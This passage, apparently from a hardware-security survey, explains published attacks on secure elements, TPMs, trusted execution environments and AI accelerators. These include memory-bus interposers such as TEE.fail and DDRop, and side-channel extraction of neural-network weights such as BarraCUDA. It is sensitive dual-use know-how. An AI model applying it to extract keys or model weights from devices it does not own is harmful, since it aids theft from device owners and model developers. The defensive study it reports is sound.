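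The fourth entry came from the security company IOActive, which read the memory directly with a focused ion beam, under which programmed and unprogrammed cells look different. The method could not yet separate the two cells in each pair and showed only whether at least one held a 1, so Raspberry Pi says that IOActive had "almost" demonstrated extraction. As a defence, Raspberry Pi recommends storing a 0 and a 1 in every pair, in either order, because this method can't distinguish the two orders. IOActive expects its method to work on other antifuse memories, but had not tested any.

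Raspberry Pi had also hired a security firm, Hextree, to test the chip. Hextree found that the fault detectors caught many voltage faults but missed enough to make attacks practical. Magnetic pulses caused faults so localised that the detectors did not respond, and two well-timed pulses could leave part of the key memory readable. Raspberry Pi admitted that it had overestimated its detectors and the cost of laser attacks. When it announced the results, it had no fix for Cullen's or Courdesses's attack in chips already made. In July 2025 it released a revised chip that corrected several of the flaws.

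### TPMs built into processors

Many computers have no separate TPM chip. Instead, a guarded processor inside the main chip runs the TPM as a program and keeps its data, encrypted, in ordinary flash storage. In 2023 Jacob, Werling, Buhren and Seifert used voltage faults to make the guarded processor in AMD's version run their own code, and obtained the secret from which it derives its storage keys. The attack took two to three hours of physical access to the computer and about $200 of equipment.

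They could then decrypt everything the TPM stored, which was enough to unlock a Windows disk whose encryption relied on the TPM alone. Adding a PIN helped less than users might expect, because a TPM normally limits the number of wrong guesses, but someone with a decrypted copy of its data can try every PIN on another machine. A long passphrase would still protect the disk, though an unattended device can't use one.

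Attackers can sometimes extract a key without opening the computer. In 2020 Moghimi, Sunar, Eisenbarth and Heninger showed that signing times revealed ECDSA nonces in Intel's built-in TPM and in a separate TPM chip from STMicroelectronics. Software on the same computer could recover the Intel TPM's key in 4 to 20 minutes. The STMicroelectronics chip's security certificate covered resistance to physical attack.

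### Reading unclonable functions

Physically unclonable functions (PUFs) store no key while the power is off, so attackers have to measure the circuit or learn its behaviour. Some PUFs accept many different inputs and produce a response to each. One well-known design sends two signals along paths meant to be identical, and its output shows which arrives first. In 2010 Rührmair and colleagues collected a few thousand responses from a simulated circuit of this kind and trained a program to predict about 99% of the others. Attacks on more complex designs need more responses.

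Other PUFs derive a single key, often from the random pattern of zeros and ones in a memory when it is switched on. The pattern never leaves the chip, so an attacker has no answers to learn from. In 2013 Helfmeier, Boit, Nedospasov and Seifert read such a pattern through the back of a chip by recording the faint infrared light from its transistors. They then altered a second chip with an ion beam until it showed the same pattern. This took expensive equipment and expert work on each chip, but it refuted the claim that nobody could clone such a circuit.

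### What a certificate covers

Secure elements usually carry a certificate under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products. The manufacturer writes a document called a security target, which defines the product, the threats it should resist and the conditions of use. An independent laboratory examines the design, and often the source code, and tries to break the product. A government-recognised body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. A rating from 1 to 5, called AVA_VAN, shows how strong an attacker the laboratory tested against, and secure elements for bank cards normally need a 5.

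The certificate applies to a particular version of the hardware and software, within the limits set by the security target. Roche explains that an evaluation of a smartcard's operating system can rely on the earlier certificate for the chip and its library, so a flaw in the library can pass into every product built on it.

FIPS 140-3, the American and Canadian standard for cryptographic modules, is closer to a checklist. Laboratories check that a module uses approved algorithms correctly and meets the requirements for one of four levels. Level 1 requires almost no physical protection, and level 2 requires that tampering leave visible signs. Level 3 adds measures such as erasing keys when someone opens a cover. Level 4 requires a response to penetration from any direction and protection against abnormal voltage and temperature. The standard has a section on side channels, but NIST, the American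 standards institute, had not set any tests for it when laboratories began submitting modules in 2020. A FIPS certificate therefore doesn't by itself mean that anyone tried to extract the key through a side channel.

### Scoring an attack

Laboratories working under the Common Criteria rate each attack by its "attack potential", a score that rises with the effort the attack requires. They score the discovery of the attack and its repetition on another device separately, then add the two together. Lomne and Roche scored their own attack on the Titan by the rules for smartcards:

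| Factor | Finding the attack | Repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | More than four months: 6 | Less than a day: 3 |
| Skill | Expertise in several fields: 7 | One expert: 4 |
| Inside knowledge of the design | None: 0 | None: 0 |
| Special test chips with known keys | None: 0 | Not applicable |
| Devices needed | Fewer than ten: 0 | Fewer than ten: 0 |
| Equipment | Magnetic measuring set-up and custom software: 3 | The same: 4 |
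| Total | 16 | 11 |

The total is 27 points. Under these rules, a score of 25 to 30 means the chip resists attackers of "moderate" potential. For the highest rating, AVA_VAN 5, the laboratory must find no practical attack that scores below 31. An evaluator who knew of this attack would therefore have had to refuse the chip that rating. The attack led to no certificate being cancelled, because those for NXP's older chips had already expired.

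Adding the two columns makes sense when a laboratory is deciding whether a new chip is ready for sale, because an attacker would have to do both parts of the work. Once someone has published the method, later attackers mainly have to repeat it, which was rated at 11 points for the Titan. A chip's protection can therefore drop sharply years after it was installed, which matters for cameras and vehicles because they often stay in service for a decade or more.

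### Eighty evaluations and one flaw

Infineon's flaw went unnoticed for 14 years. Roche counts about 80 Common Criteria evaluations of the affected chips and library between 2010 and 2024. He says these were at the highest level, although in his detailed account he puts the TPMs one step lower, at AVA_VAN 4. A chip can therefore hold a top certificate and still have a flaw that lets an attacker extract its key in minutes.

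Roche found that a single laboratory, TÜViT, had carried out all 80 evaluations, and that many covered new versions or renewals for the same few families of chips, so they do not show that 80 separate teams missed the flaw. Roche knew of no earlier side-channel attack on the algorithm, and he quotes a 2020 paper that described it as safe for this purpose because no attack had been published. Evaluators who concentrated on known attacks would have had little reason to suspect it.

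In 2019 ANSSI compared how different laboratories work by giving the same device to all ten licensed for France's basic certification scheme. The device, WooKey, is a USB storage unit that encrypts its contents and unlocks with a smartcard and two PINs. ANSSI deliberately assigned most laboratories tasks outside their usual field, so software specialists mainly tested hardware and vice versa.

*Inter-CESTI* describes 15 lines of attack from the exercise. One laboratory found a way for a program to gain extra privileges in the operating system, and another exploited a leak in the calculation that checks whether the device's stored keys are genuine. Several tested the start-up software independently, using voltage faults, magnetic pulses or mathematical analysis of the code. The laboratories found useful attacks even outside their speciality, and tests by several teams covered methods that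 one team might have skipped. But the laboratories did different work, so the results can't be used to rank them or show how often they would agree. The exercise also excluded lasers, ion beams and the certified parts of the smartcards, so it gives no evidence about how well a secure element resists such attacks.

### How the makers responded

Yubico was already replacing Infineon's library with its own when Roche contacted it in April 2024. It released the change in firmware 5.7 in May, and Roche confirmed on new keys that his attack no longer applied. Owners can't update a YubiKey's firmware, so keys sold with older versions keep the flaw. By July, Infineon had a working fix that makes the mask as long as the nonce. It offered Roche a corrected chip to test, but he declined because he could not have verified the change properly without the source code. As far as NinjaLab knew when it published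 the attack in September, the fix had not yet passed a Common Criteria evaluation.

In the Titan case, NXP confirmed that all versions of its elliptic-curve library up to 2.9 were vulnerable on the affected chip families. Google acknowledged the finding but paid no reward, because it considered the flaw NXP's problem.

Online services can also limit the damage. Each login key counts the logins it signs. If a copy and the original are both in use, a service will eventually receive a count that is too low and can lock the account, though the copy may work once before then. This check helps less if the attacker has captured the original, because no second device is then sending messages.

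Makers and researchers point out that these attacks need physical access, skill and equipment for each device. Gizmodo's *It's Possible to Clone YubiKeys Thanks to a Newly Discovered Vulnerability* quotes a warning that an attacker may also need a username, password or PIN. NinjaLab still advises people to use the affected keys, because phishing is a far more common threat than a stolen and copied key.

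The argument about cost per device is sound when each device has its own key, as with login keys, but not when the whole fleet shares one secret. The strength of the chip and the chance of an undiscovered flaw then matter much more.

### Chips that resisted

Published attacks show that particular chips failed, but not how often chips resist attack. Researchers who fail to break a chip rarely have a paper to publish, and evaluation laboratories normally keep their test results confidential, so outsiders can't count the unsuccessful attempts.

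EUCLEAK nearly became one of the unpublished failures. Roche first looked for a weakness in the curve multiplication and found none. He then attacked the inversion, but his first version did not work, and he closed the project in the summer of 2023. He reopened it early the next year and had a private key by April. If he had stopped in 2023, neither attempt would have become public, and the certificates would have looked more reliable than they were. The RP2350 contest could have misled people in the same way. The chip was unbroken after the first month, but the contest had four winning attacks by the end of the year.

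Raspberry Pi's second contest is a rare public record of a defence that held for a time. It tested the company's AES software, which the RP2350 uses to decrypt its programs at start-up. The software splits sensitive values into random parts so that no single measurement reveals them, and reads memory in random order. The contest began in July 2025. About three months later, Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 hacking challenge 2* (2025) reported no winner, though some teams said they were making progress, and extended the deadline to the end of the year.

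After almost six months, the challenge still had no winner. *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* (Raspberry Pi, 2026) announced that contestants could turn off the random memory order, and *Raspberry Pi Relaxes the Rules for Its RP2040 Hacking Challenge* (Halfacree, 2026) gave the new deadline as 30 April. An attack under the relaxed rules would defeat a weaker version of the software than the one contestants had failed to break.

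## Attacks on trusted execution environments and the memory beside them

A secure element is too small to hold a large model, so a device has to run the model on its main processor or an accelerator and keep the weights in separate memory chips, connected by a memory bus. An attacker who opens the case can reach the chips and the bus wires, and doesn't need to break into the processor if the data they want passes over the bus.

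### How memory encryption works

Intel and AMD put encryption in the memory controller, the part of the processor that reads and writes memory. According to *YAVIN* (2026), which proposes a secure design for computing inside memory chips, both companies' controllers encrypt all the data they send out with AES-XTS, a mode of the AES cipher, and decrypt it when it comes back. The key stays in the processor, and programs run without changes.

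On servers, memory encryption is part of a trusted execution environment (TEE). Intel's SGX protects part of a program. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that a customer rents from a cloud company. They are meant to keep the customer's data secret even from that company, and the customer checks an attestation before sending secrets.

Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues note in *Proof of Cloud* (2025) that memory encryption counters cold-boot attacks and later analysis of the memory, in which an attacker reads the chips after cutting the power. It protects less against an attacker who monitors the memory bus while the machine runs.

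### Equal data, equal ciphertext

AES-XTS calculates each block of ciphertext C from the key K, the memory address a and the data m:

C = E_K(a, m)

The encryption formula includes the memory address, known as the tweak, so equal data produces different ciphertext at different addresses. But nothing in the formula changes with time, so the encryption is deterministic. If a program writes the same data to the same address twice under the same key, the same ciphertext crosses the bus both times.

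The made-up table below shows a program writing two-bit values to a single address. The attacker knows the first four values, perhaps because the program always starts by writing them in that order. The last four are parts of a secret number. The table shortens each ciphertext block to two characters, but real blocks are 16 bytes long.

| Data written | Does the attacker know it beforehand? | Deterministic ciphertext | Ciphertext if the tweak changes on every write |
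|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | Yes | 7C | 3A |
| 01 | Yes | E1 | 90 |
| 10 | Yes | 09 | C7 |
| 11 | Yes | B4 | 1E |
| 01 | No | E1 | 5D |
| 11 | No | B4 | 82 |
| 01 | No | E1 | F3 |
| 00 | No | 7C | 46 |

With deterministic encryption, the attacker can use the first four rows as a dictionary to read the secret, 01 11 01 00, without learning the encryption key. He can't do this with the last column because it contains nothing he can compare.

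A dictionary works only if the data can take few values, and Intel describes the attack as one on "low entropy" data. Model weights are a poor target because a 16-byte block can hold sixteen 8-bit weights, which allows far too many combinations to list. Cryptographic keys are a better target, since software often processes them a few bits at a time. An attacker who gets the right key can obtain the weights indirectly, for example by forging an attestation so that a server sends them.

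### TEE.fail

Chuang, Seto and colleagues at Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed such an attack in *TEE.fail* in October 2025. Their bus interposer for DDR5, the current generation of server memory, cost under $1,000 to build. They used outdated logic analysers (instruments that record digital signals) and parts from second-hand marketplaces, and assembled the interposer with tweezers and simple soldering irons. They say earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000, citing *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* by Lee, Jung and colleagues. That attack recorded the addresses on the bus, which travel unencrypted and reveal which parts of memory a program uses.

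Chuang and colleagues targeted the key that Intel's software uses to certify a machine's attestation keys. The software signs with ECDSA, so a single leaked nonce reveals the private key. To multiply the curve point by the nonce, the software takes a few bits of the nonce at a time and uses them to pick an entry from a precomputed table of multiples. Chuang and colleagues recorded the ciphertexts of the table entries and matched them to the ciphertext of each entry the software picked, which revealed the nonce bits. They needed only one signing operation to recover the key.

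The attacked machine had all of Intel's updates and the highest trust status. The attackers could use its key to sign attestations for any software on any computer, protected or not.

The attack also affected Nvidia's protection for AI workloads. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the protected mode of Nvidia's graphics processors depends on a TEE in the main processor. Chuang and colleagues forged the main processor's attestation and presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. Two applications, one of them a chat interface for a language model, then passed Nvidia's check while running with no TEE protection.

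Researchers also attacked Secret, a blockchain network that runs private contracts inside SGX. Every participating machine holds the same master key, so by extracting one machine's private key from the memory bus, they obtained the master key and could read the whole network's confidential data. On AMD's newest servers, they recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library. AMD had added a feature that hides ciphertext from other software on the machine, but not from someone reading the bus. OpenSSL's code also takes the same time for every key, which prevents timing attacks but doesn't change what the ciphertext reveals.

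Besides using the interposer, Chuang and colleagues had to modify the operating system's kernel so that the data they wanted went to the one memory module they could watch, and so that the protected program ran in small steps. They also had to force data out of the processor's cache, because data that stays in the cache never reaches the bus. Published accounts disagree on how long the attack takes. Schneier (2025) gives three minutes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by a developer at a blockchain company that uses TEEs, gives about 15 minutes.

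### Other attacks on the memory bus

WireTap, by many of the same researchers, came out a month earlier and used the same dictionary method on DDR4, the previous memory generation. According to the developer's essay, the researchers used a stolen SGX key to forge an attestation and join Secret's test network, which then sent them its secret seed.

Battering RAM changes memory traffic as well as observing it. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed the attack, which uses an interposer that KU Leuven says costs less than €50. The interposer makes two addresses lead to the same place in the memory chip, which is known as aliasing. An attacker can use one address to copy or replace what the processor stored through the other. If the attacker puts old ciphertext back at its original address, it decrypts normally because the address and the key haven't changed. The team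 had already shown an aliasing attack in 2024, and Intel and AMD responded with software fixes. The new interposer behaves normally at first and starts redirecting addresses only when the attacker flips a switch, according to a statement by the researchers quoted in The Hacker News (2025).

In September 2026, several of the same researchers published *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), a version for DDR5, where aliasing from the bus is impractical. They built a small board that makes the memory discard a write by introducing an error into the command, and that suppresses the warning the memory would normally send back. The old data stays in place, and the processor later accepts it as current. On TDX, the researchers used this to put a protected virtual machine into debug mode and forge attestations. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing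 defenses* reports a more limited effect on AMD's SEV-SNP.

| Attack | Memory | What the interposer does | Cost | Time | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Records ciphertext | Under $1,000 | Under 45 minutes | SGX signing key |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Redirects addresses | Under €50 | Works at the flip of a switch once installed | Reading and writing of SGX-protected memory |
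| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Records ciphertext | Under $1,000 | 3 to 15 minutes | Signing key for SGX and TDX attestation |
| DDRop | DDR5 | Discards writes | Under $200 | Installed in minutes | Forged TDX attestation |

### The makers' position

Intel and AMD don't treat these attacks as flaws in their products. Intel says AES-XTS memory encryption offers limited confidentiality against physical attackers and no protection against altered or replayed data. It points out that it published these limits in 2021, and it declined to register WireTap and Battering RAM as vulnerabilities. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on DDR5. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP and that AMD plans no mitigation.

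Gu and colleagues explain that Nvidia's threat model covers attackers who tap the connection between the main processor and the graphics processor, but not those who open the graphics processor's package. Nvidia therefore leaves the memory inside that package unencrypted while the chip runs.

These positions match what the companies had published, and they are reasonable for a server behind locked doors. Chuang and colleagues object that many customers use TEEs because they don't want to trust whoever runs the server. The problem is worse on an edge device, because the person holding it may be the attacker.

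The exclusion also covers some chips sold for use outside data centres. In 2026 AMD published two bulletins about researchers who had read designs out of its older 7-series programmable chips by shining light through the back of the silicon. The company called this kind of access "outside the threat model", according to TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*. AMD has since announced edge AI chips with a layer of sensors bonded to the back, which stop the chip from starting if someone tampers with or removes them. The first samples are due in the second half of 2027. The sensors protect only the processor, so data in the memory chips beside it would still need encryption.

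### Better encryption

A processor could stop dictionary attacks by changing the tweak on every write, as in the last column of the table. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers did this. Sakurai (2026) says in *TEE Anchor* that it resisted such attacks, but that Intel discontinued it, partly for performance reasons. The processor had to store and protect a counter for every block of memory, which took up space and slowed access.

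Chuang and colleagues say that Intel moved to deterministic encryption to raise the amount of memory it could protect from 512 MB to 1 TB. The increase matters for AI because the 8-billion-parameter model that Wang and colleagues used in their tests needs about 15 times the older limit. A designer who wants both the stronger, non-deterministic encryption and a large model has to find a way to track changes to memory with less overhead.

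An update can't add this to existing processors, because the encryption engine is fixed in the hardware. Some recent Intel server processors have an integrity mode that checks whether data has changed, and Intel says it gives additional protection against aliasing attacks such as Battering RAM. But an integrity check alone doesn't prove that data is current, because an attacker can restore an old block together with its old check value, and the two will still match.

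### Checking where the machine stands

Since interposers need physical access, another remedy is to prove that a machine is in a guarded building. An ordinary attestation identifies the processor and its software but not its location. The developer's essay gives the example of Google, which publishes the firmware for its protected virtual machines. The developer could run that firmware in a basement, and the attestation would look the same as one from Google's data centre.

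Sakurai's TEE Anchor adds a second certificate that links a processor to the organisation running it. The organisation reads the processor's unique number and signs a certificate containing it. A customer who later receives an attestation checks that the processor number in it matches one of these certificates. An attacker who extracts a key from his own machine can still forge attestations, but Intel's or AMD's certificate ties that key to his processor, which the organisation never registered, so they fail this check. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's tests.

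Intel has proposed a similar scheme for its own processors, and AMD gives registered cloud companies a signing key that identifies them. Rezabek and colleagues instead link the attestation to a TPM that the cloud company has certified. The group Proof of Cloud has human witnesses confirm that a particular provider controls a particular machine. According to the developer's essay, this doesn't scale well because someone has to verify every processor.

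All these schemes depend on keeping the registered machine out of attackers' reach. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's own machines, but a delivery robot operates where attackers can reach it. Its maker could register its processor, but the certificate would still be valid after a thief stole the robot, and any key he extracted would belong to a registered processor.

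Adding a satellite position wouldn't solve this. A delivery robot is supposed to be in public places, so a correct position doesn't show that it is safe. A thief who has the signing key can also claim any position. The maker can revoke the certificate once it notices the theft. Servers would then refuse to send the robot new secrets, but the thief would keep the secrets already stored on it.

### Memory in edge devices

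WireTap, Battering RAM, TEE.fail and DDRop all targeted servers. Most phones and many other edge devices use Arm processors with TrustZone. *T-Edge* (2024), a design for protected computing on edge devices, and *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), a survey of the field, both confirm that standard TrustZone doesn't encrypt memory. Unless the device maker has added encryption, data crosses the memory bus unencrypted, and an attacker on the bus can read it without a dictionary.

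Large models are especially exposed. A processor's cache holds megabytes, while a language model's weights can take up gigabytes, so the processor has to fetch most of them from memory again for each word it generates. A complete recording of that traffic would contain nearly every weight. This is an inference from how the hardware works. The four server attacks produced keys, forged attestations and access to protected memory, but they didn't copy a model.

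The equipment carries over less easily to phones and small boards, where the memory is usually soldered to the board or stacked on top of the processor. The interposers fit between a server's memory module and its slot. Without a slot, an attacker would have to remove the memory chip without damaging it and fit a custom adapter underneath, which takes more skill. The prices in the table therefore don't apply to phones, but they are a better guide for industrial computers and other edge machines with plug-in memory.

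The server attacks also relied on control of the operating system, which a server's operator already has. On a device with secure boot, an attacker may first have to break the start-up software to get that control. An attacker who only records unencrypted memory traffic doesn't need it, because the device loads the model on its own. If a stolen camera restarts without a passcode, a thief can attach recording equipment while the power is off and then switch the camera on.

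Help Net Security's *Windows 11’s strongest security defenses can be bypassed without a screwdriver* (2026) describes how researchers extended aliasing attacks from servers to ordinary PCs without using an interposer. Many consumer memory modules let software rewrite the chip that stores their capacity. Entering a false capacity creates extra addresses that point to memory already in use, and the researchers used these addresses to read data from protected areas of Windows. The attacker needs privileged access to the system but doesn't have to open the case.

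*T-Edge* lists several ways to protect an Arm device's memory. A chip maker can add an encryption engine to the memory controller, or software can encrypt data before it leaves the processor. The device can also work in the small memory on the processor chip and keep only encrypted data outside it. On-chip memory can hold keys, but a large model would have to pass through it in pieces, as in designs that stream encrypted weights. Arm's newer Confidential Compute Architecture protects whole virtual machines, but Sakurai found no production hardware for it in 2026 and had to test on an emulator.

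On-chip memory isn't completely safe either. *From Temporary Access to Persistent Surveillance* (2026), a study of attacks on smart-home devices, cites UntrustZone, an attack that recovers credentials from on-chip memory protected by TrustZone. Data left in such memory for a long time slightly ages the transistors that hold it. An attacker can speed up the ageing with heat and high voltage, then find traces of the data in the pattern of values in the memory when it is next switched on.

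*T-Edge* argues that a cold-boot attack usually affects only one application on one device, but that limit doesn't apply when the attack exposes model weights or a secret shared across a fleet.

### Reading a TPM's wires

Exposed wires also connect a separate TPM to the main processor, and they carry any disk key the TPM releases at start-up. *Not Discrete Enough* (Werling, Zahin and Seifert, 2025) cites an attack that read the key in transit with a microcontroller board costing about $5.

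Some of Moxa's industrial computers, which companies install in the field, encrypt their storage with a key held in a separate TPM. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-0714* (2026) describes how an attacker who opens one of these computers can record the TPM's messages and decrypt the storage. The entry lists extended possession of the device and suitable equipment as requirements, but a thief has plenty of time. Moxa responded by encrypting the messages. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-9266 Detail* (June 2026), a mistake in setting up the encrypted session made the fix ineffective, and an attacker could still obtain the disk key.

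Encryption that works correctly stops someone from reading the key off the wires, but Werling and colleagues showed another attack that it doesn't stop. The TPM releases the key only if its registers hold the expected fingerprint of the start-up software. At each step of start-up, the TPM combines the register's old value with a measurement m of the next piece of software, using a hash function H:

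new value = H(old value ‖ m)

The symbol ‖ means that one value follows the other. Software can add measurements but can't remove them, so a computer that has started the wrong software shouldn't be able to return to the expected value. This protection fails if an attacker resets the TPM alone while the computer keeps running. The registers return to their starting values, and the attacker can then send the measurements of a normal start-up. The TPM then releases the disk key to the attacker's software.

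Researchers found this weakness in an early TPM in 2004. Werling and colleagues reproduced it on a laptop and a workstation running Windows 11 with its default TPM-only encryption. They decrypted both disks within ten minutes of physical access, using jumper cables costing at most $5. The attacker must be able to start the computer from their own system and reset the TPM separately, though some designs may prevent a separate reset.

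Werling and colleagues recommend adding a PIN or building the TPM into the main processor, where it has no exposed wires. Only the built-in TPM suits an unattended camera. It would stop both attacks on the wires. But if it is as vulnerable to voltage faults as AMD's version was, a thief who keeps the camera would need only a few more hours and a couple of hundred dollars more.

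## Measuring model weights out of AI accelerators

Even if a captured camera keeps its keys secret and encrypts its memory, the power consumption and magnetic field of its accelerator still depend on the weights it multiplies. In 2019, Batina, Bhasin, Jap and Picek showed that such emissions, long used to extract keys, can also reveal the weights of a neural network running on a microcontroller, a small, simple processor.

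### Recovering one weight

The attacker gives the device known inputs and records its emissions while the network runs. Each recording is called a trace. The attacker then tries every plausible value of a weight, working out what the chip would have calculated from the inputs with that value and predicting how strong the emission would have been. The attacker keeps the value whose predictions correlate best with the traces.

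Attackers commonly predict that the emission grows with the number of 1s in a result's binary form. In the made-up example below, a chip multiplies a secret weight by five known inputs, and the attacker considers the candidates 3, 5 and 7. If the weight is 5 and the input is 3, the product is 15, or 1111 in binary, so the attacker predicts an emission level of 4.

| Known input | Measured emission | Prediction for weight 3 | Prediction for weight 5 | Prediction for weight 7 |
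|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 39 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 32 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 28 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | 41 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Correlation with the measurements | | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.60 |

A correlation of 1 means that the two series rise and fall in exact proportion, so the attacker concludes that the weight is 5. Real signals are much weaker than the noise, so an attack may need millions of traces.

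This method can't distinguish a weight of 3 from a weight of 6, because doubling a binary number adds a 0 to the end but no 1s. Attackers therefore target the running sum that a neuron builds up, not the separate products. The chip multiplies each input x_j by its weight w_j and adds the result to the sum so far:

s_j = s_{j−1} + w_j·x_j

Once the attacker knows the first weight, he can calculate s_1 for every input and use it to test guesses for the second weight. No earlier sum exists for the first weight, so he may have to guess the first two weights together. After recovering a whole layer, he calculates its outputs and uses them as the known inputs of the next layer. A mistake in one weight can therefore cause mistakes in later ones.

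### BarraCUDA and Nvidia's edge processors

In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2025) carried out the first such attack to recover weights from a graphics processor, using two of Nvidia's Jetson modules. They removed the heatsink, cooled the chip with a fan, and placed a magnetic probe between capacitors beside the chip. They targeted a version of EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier. The attacker must know the network's architecture and own an identical module to learn when each weight affects the emission.

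The Jetson Nano stored the weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers, which have about 35,000 possible values between −5 and 5, the range that Horvath and colleagues searched. The Jetson Orin Nano stored them as 8-bit integers, which have only 256 possible values, but one of its instructions multiplies four weights by four inputs and adds up the results. An attacker then has to guess all four weights together, out of 2^32 combinations, unless he can set three of the inputs to zero. He can do this in the first layer but does not directly control the inputs of deeper layers.

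| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integer |
| Layers attacked | 2 | 1 |
| Parameters reported as extracted | 9,564 | 316 |
| Most traces needed for a parameter | 20 million | 3 million |
| Recording the traces | 10 days | 1 day |
| Aligning the traces | 1 to 2 days | 1 day |
| Analysis per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |

EfficientNet-B0 normally has about 5.3 million parameters, so even the larger figure is less than 0.2% of the network. That figure is uncertain, because the paper's text describes extracting "a kernel", a small group of weights, from the first two layers.

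*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026), co-written by three of the five researchers behind BarraCUDA, reports two further limits of that attack. The attacked network had random weights instead of trained ones. When the attack tested guesses for a weight, it used the true values of the earlier weights, which a real attacker wouldn't have. A simulation under the same conditions recovered 86% of the first layer's weights and 76% of the second layer's exactly, which the paper describes as consistent with BarraCUDA's results. BarraCUDA therefore shows that these chips leak individual weights, but not that anyone can extract a working model from them.

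Nvidia acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access, which the owner of a street camera can't do.

*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) improved the method and applied it to the Orin Nano's Tensor Cores, circuits that specialise in multiplying matrices. These circuits use the same weight in many calculations at once, so the researchers predicted the combined emission of those calculations. They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network. The paper gives the average number of traces per weight as 300,000 in one sentence and 100,000 in the next. By also combining emissions from three different moments, they recovered one weight after about 10,000 traces. As before, they had to set three of every four inputs to zero.

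### What the Edge TPU attack recovered

In December 2024 Kurian, Dubey, Yaman and Aysu published an attack on Google's Edge TPU, an accelerator for small devices. Their university, NC State, announced it in *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models*, which says they recreated a stolen model with 99.91% accuracy. However, the paper's abstract describes an attack on hyperparameters: the type and size of each layer, the number and spacing of its filters and its activation function. These settings make up the network's architecture and do not include its weights.

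The researchers recorded the magnetic field above the chip and split the recording into layers. They compared the first layer with 5,000 signatures recorded on an identical chip, used the best match to choose the 5,000 signatures to try for the second layer, and repeated this for the rest of the network. The announcement also mentions a working copy or "very close surrogate" of the model, but doesn't explain where its weights came from. An attacker with only the architecture would still need suitable data to retrain the network. The architecture is still useful, though, because BarraCUDA can't start without it.

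### Assumptions about the attacker

*SoK: Neural Network Extraction Through Physical Side Channels* (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, 2024) catalogued 27 attacks that aimed at architectures, weights or inputs. The targets ranged from microcontrollers to graphics processors, and the weights from single bits to 32-bit numbers. Of these attacks, only BarraCUDA recovered weights from a graphics processor. Potluri and Koushanfar found a similar gap in their survey. About 64% of the research they counted, including work on defences, concerned hardware that performs one calculation at a time, whereas most commercial accelerators perform many at once.

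All the attacks in the catalogue assume that the attacker can get close to a device that has no countermeasures and has an identical one to practice on. To recover weights, he must also know the architecture and the exact inputs. Someone who has captured a camera can meet most of these conditions by buying a second camera and controlling what the first one films. But a camera's software usually crops and rescales each picture before it reaches the network, so he would also have to work out these steps to know the exact inputs.

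Attacks on the architecture rely on guesses about common designs, such as the assumption that filters are square. Horváth and colleagues showed that a 1×4 filter and a 2×2 filter produce very similar traces, differing only slightly in timing. An attacker who wrongly assumes a square filter would look for weights in the wrong arrangement.

### Why networks are harder to measure than ciphers

Qaiss and colleagues simulated an attacker with noise-free traces. Even with 150,000 traces, the attacker couldn't recover every weight of a small image classifier exactly. By comparison, recovering an AES key from noise-free traces takes fewer than ten.

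One cause is rounding. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring 16-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.008 apart. If the running sum is 8, adding either 0.001 or 0.002 leaves it at 8, so two slightly different weights give the same result and the same emission. This becomes more common as the sum grows.

A cipher scrambles its data so that the values at every stage look random, whereas a classifier discards detail until only a label is left. The values in a classifier's deeper layers therefore vary less, and some are almost always zero. The attacker needs variation to tell one candidate from another, so real photographs worked better than random inputs because they produced more varied values in those layers.

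An attacker who only wants a copy that classifies as accurately as the original needs far fewer traces, because small errors in the weights often disappear through rounding.

| Target | Layers | Size | Noise-free traces needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES | Not applicable | 16-byte key | Fewer than 10, for the exact key |
| Small image classifier | 8 | 550,000 weights | 5,000, for equal accuracy |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million weights | 20,000, for equal accuracy |
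| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million weights | More than 200,000; the attack failed |

The failed attack on ResNet-18 used more than $5,000 of computing. ResNet-18 is about the same size as VGG-11, which suggests that depth matters more than the number of weights.

Qaiss and colleagues then added as much noise as they estimated was present in BarraCUDA's measurements. With 12 million traces of a trained EfficientNet-B0, the simulated attack recovered 34% of the first layer's weights and less than 2% of the second layer's. They had to infer the noise level, and better measurements would reduce the noise. They also tested only floating-point networks and say that integer networks, which are common on edge devices, may be easier to attack.

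### Estimating the effort for a billion weights

At six minutes per weight, based on BarraCUDA's published times, analyzing a network with a billion 16-bit weights would take roughly 100 million hours, or about 11,400 years on one computer. Ten thousand computers would need about 14 months if they could share the work evenly. At an assumed 10 cents per computer-hour, the analysis would cost $10 million.

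The measurements don't grow in the same way, because a trace of one complete run contains the emissions of every weight. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey, says that BarraCUDA's ten days of recording produced around 15 million traces. If the larger network needs the same number, and the chip takes 20 milliseconds to go through all the network's weights once, the runs would take three and a half days.

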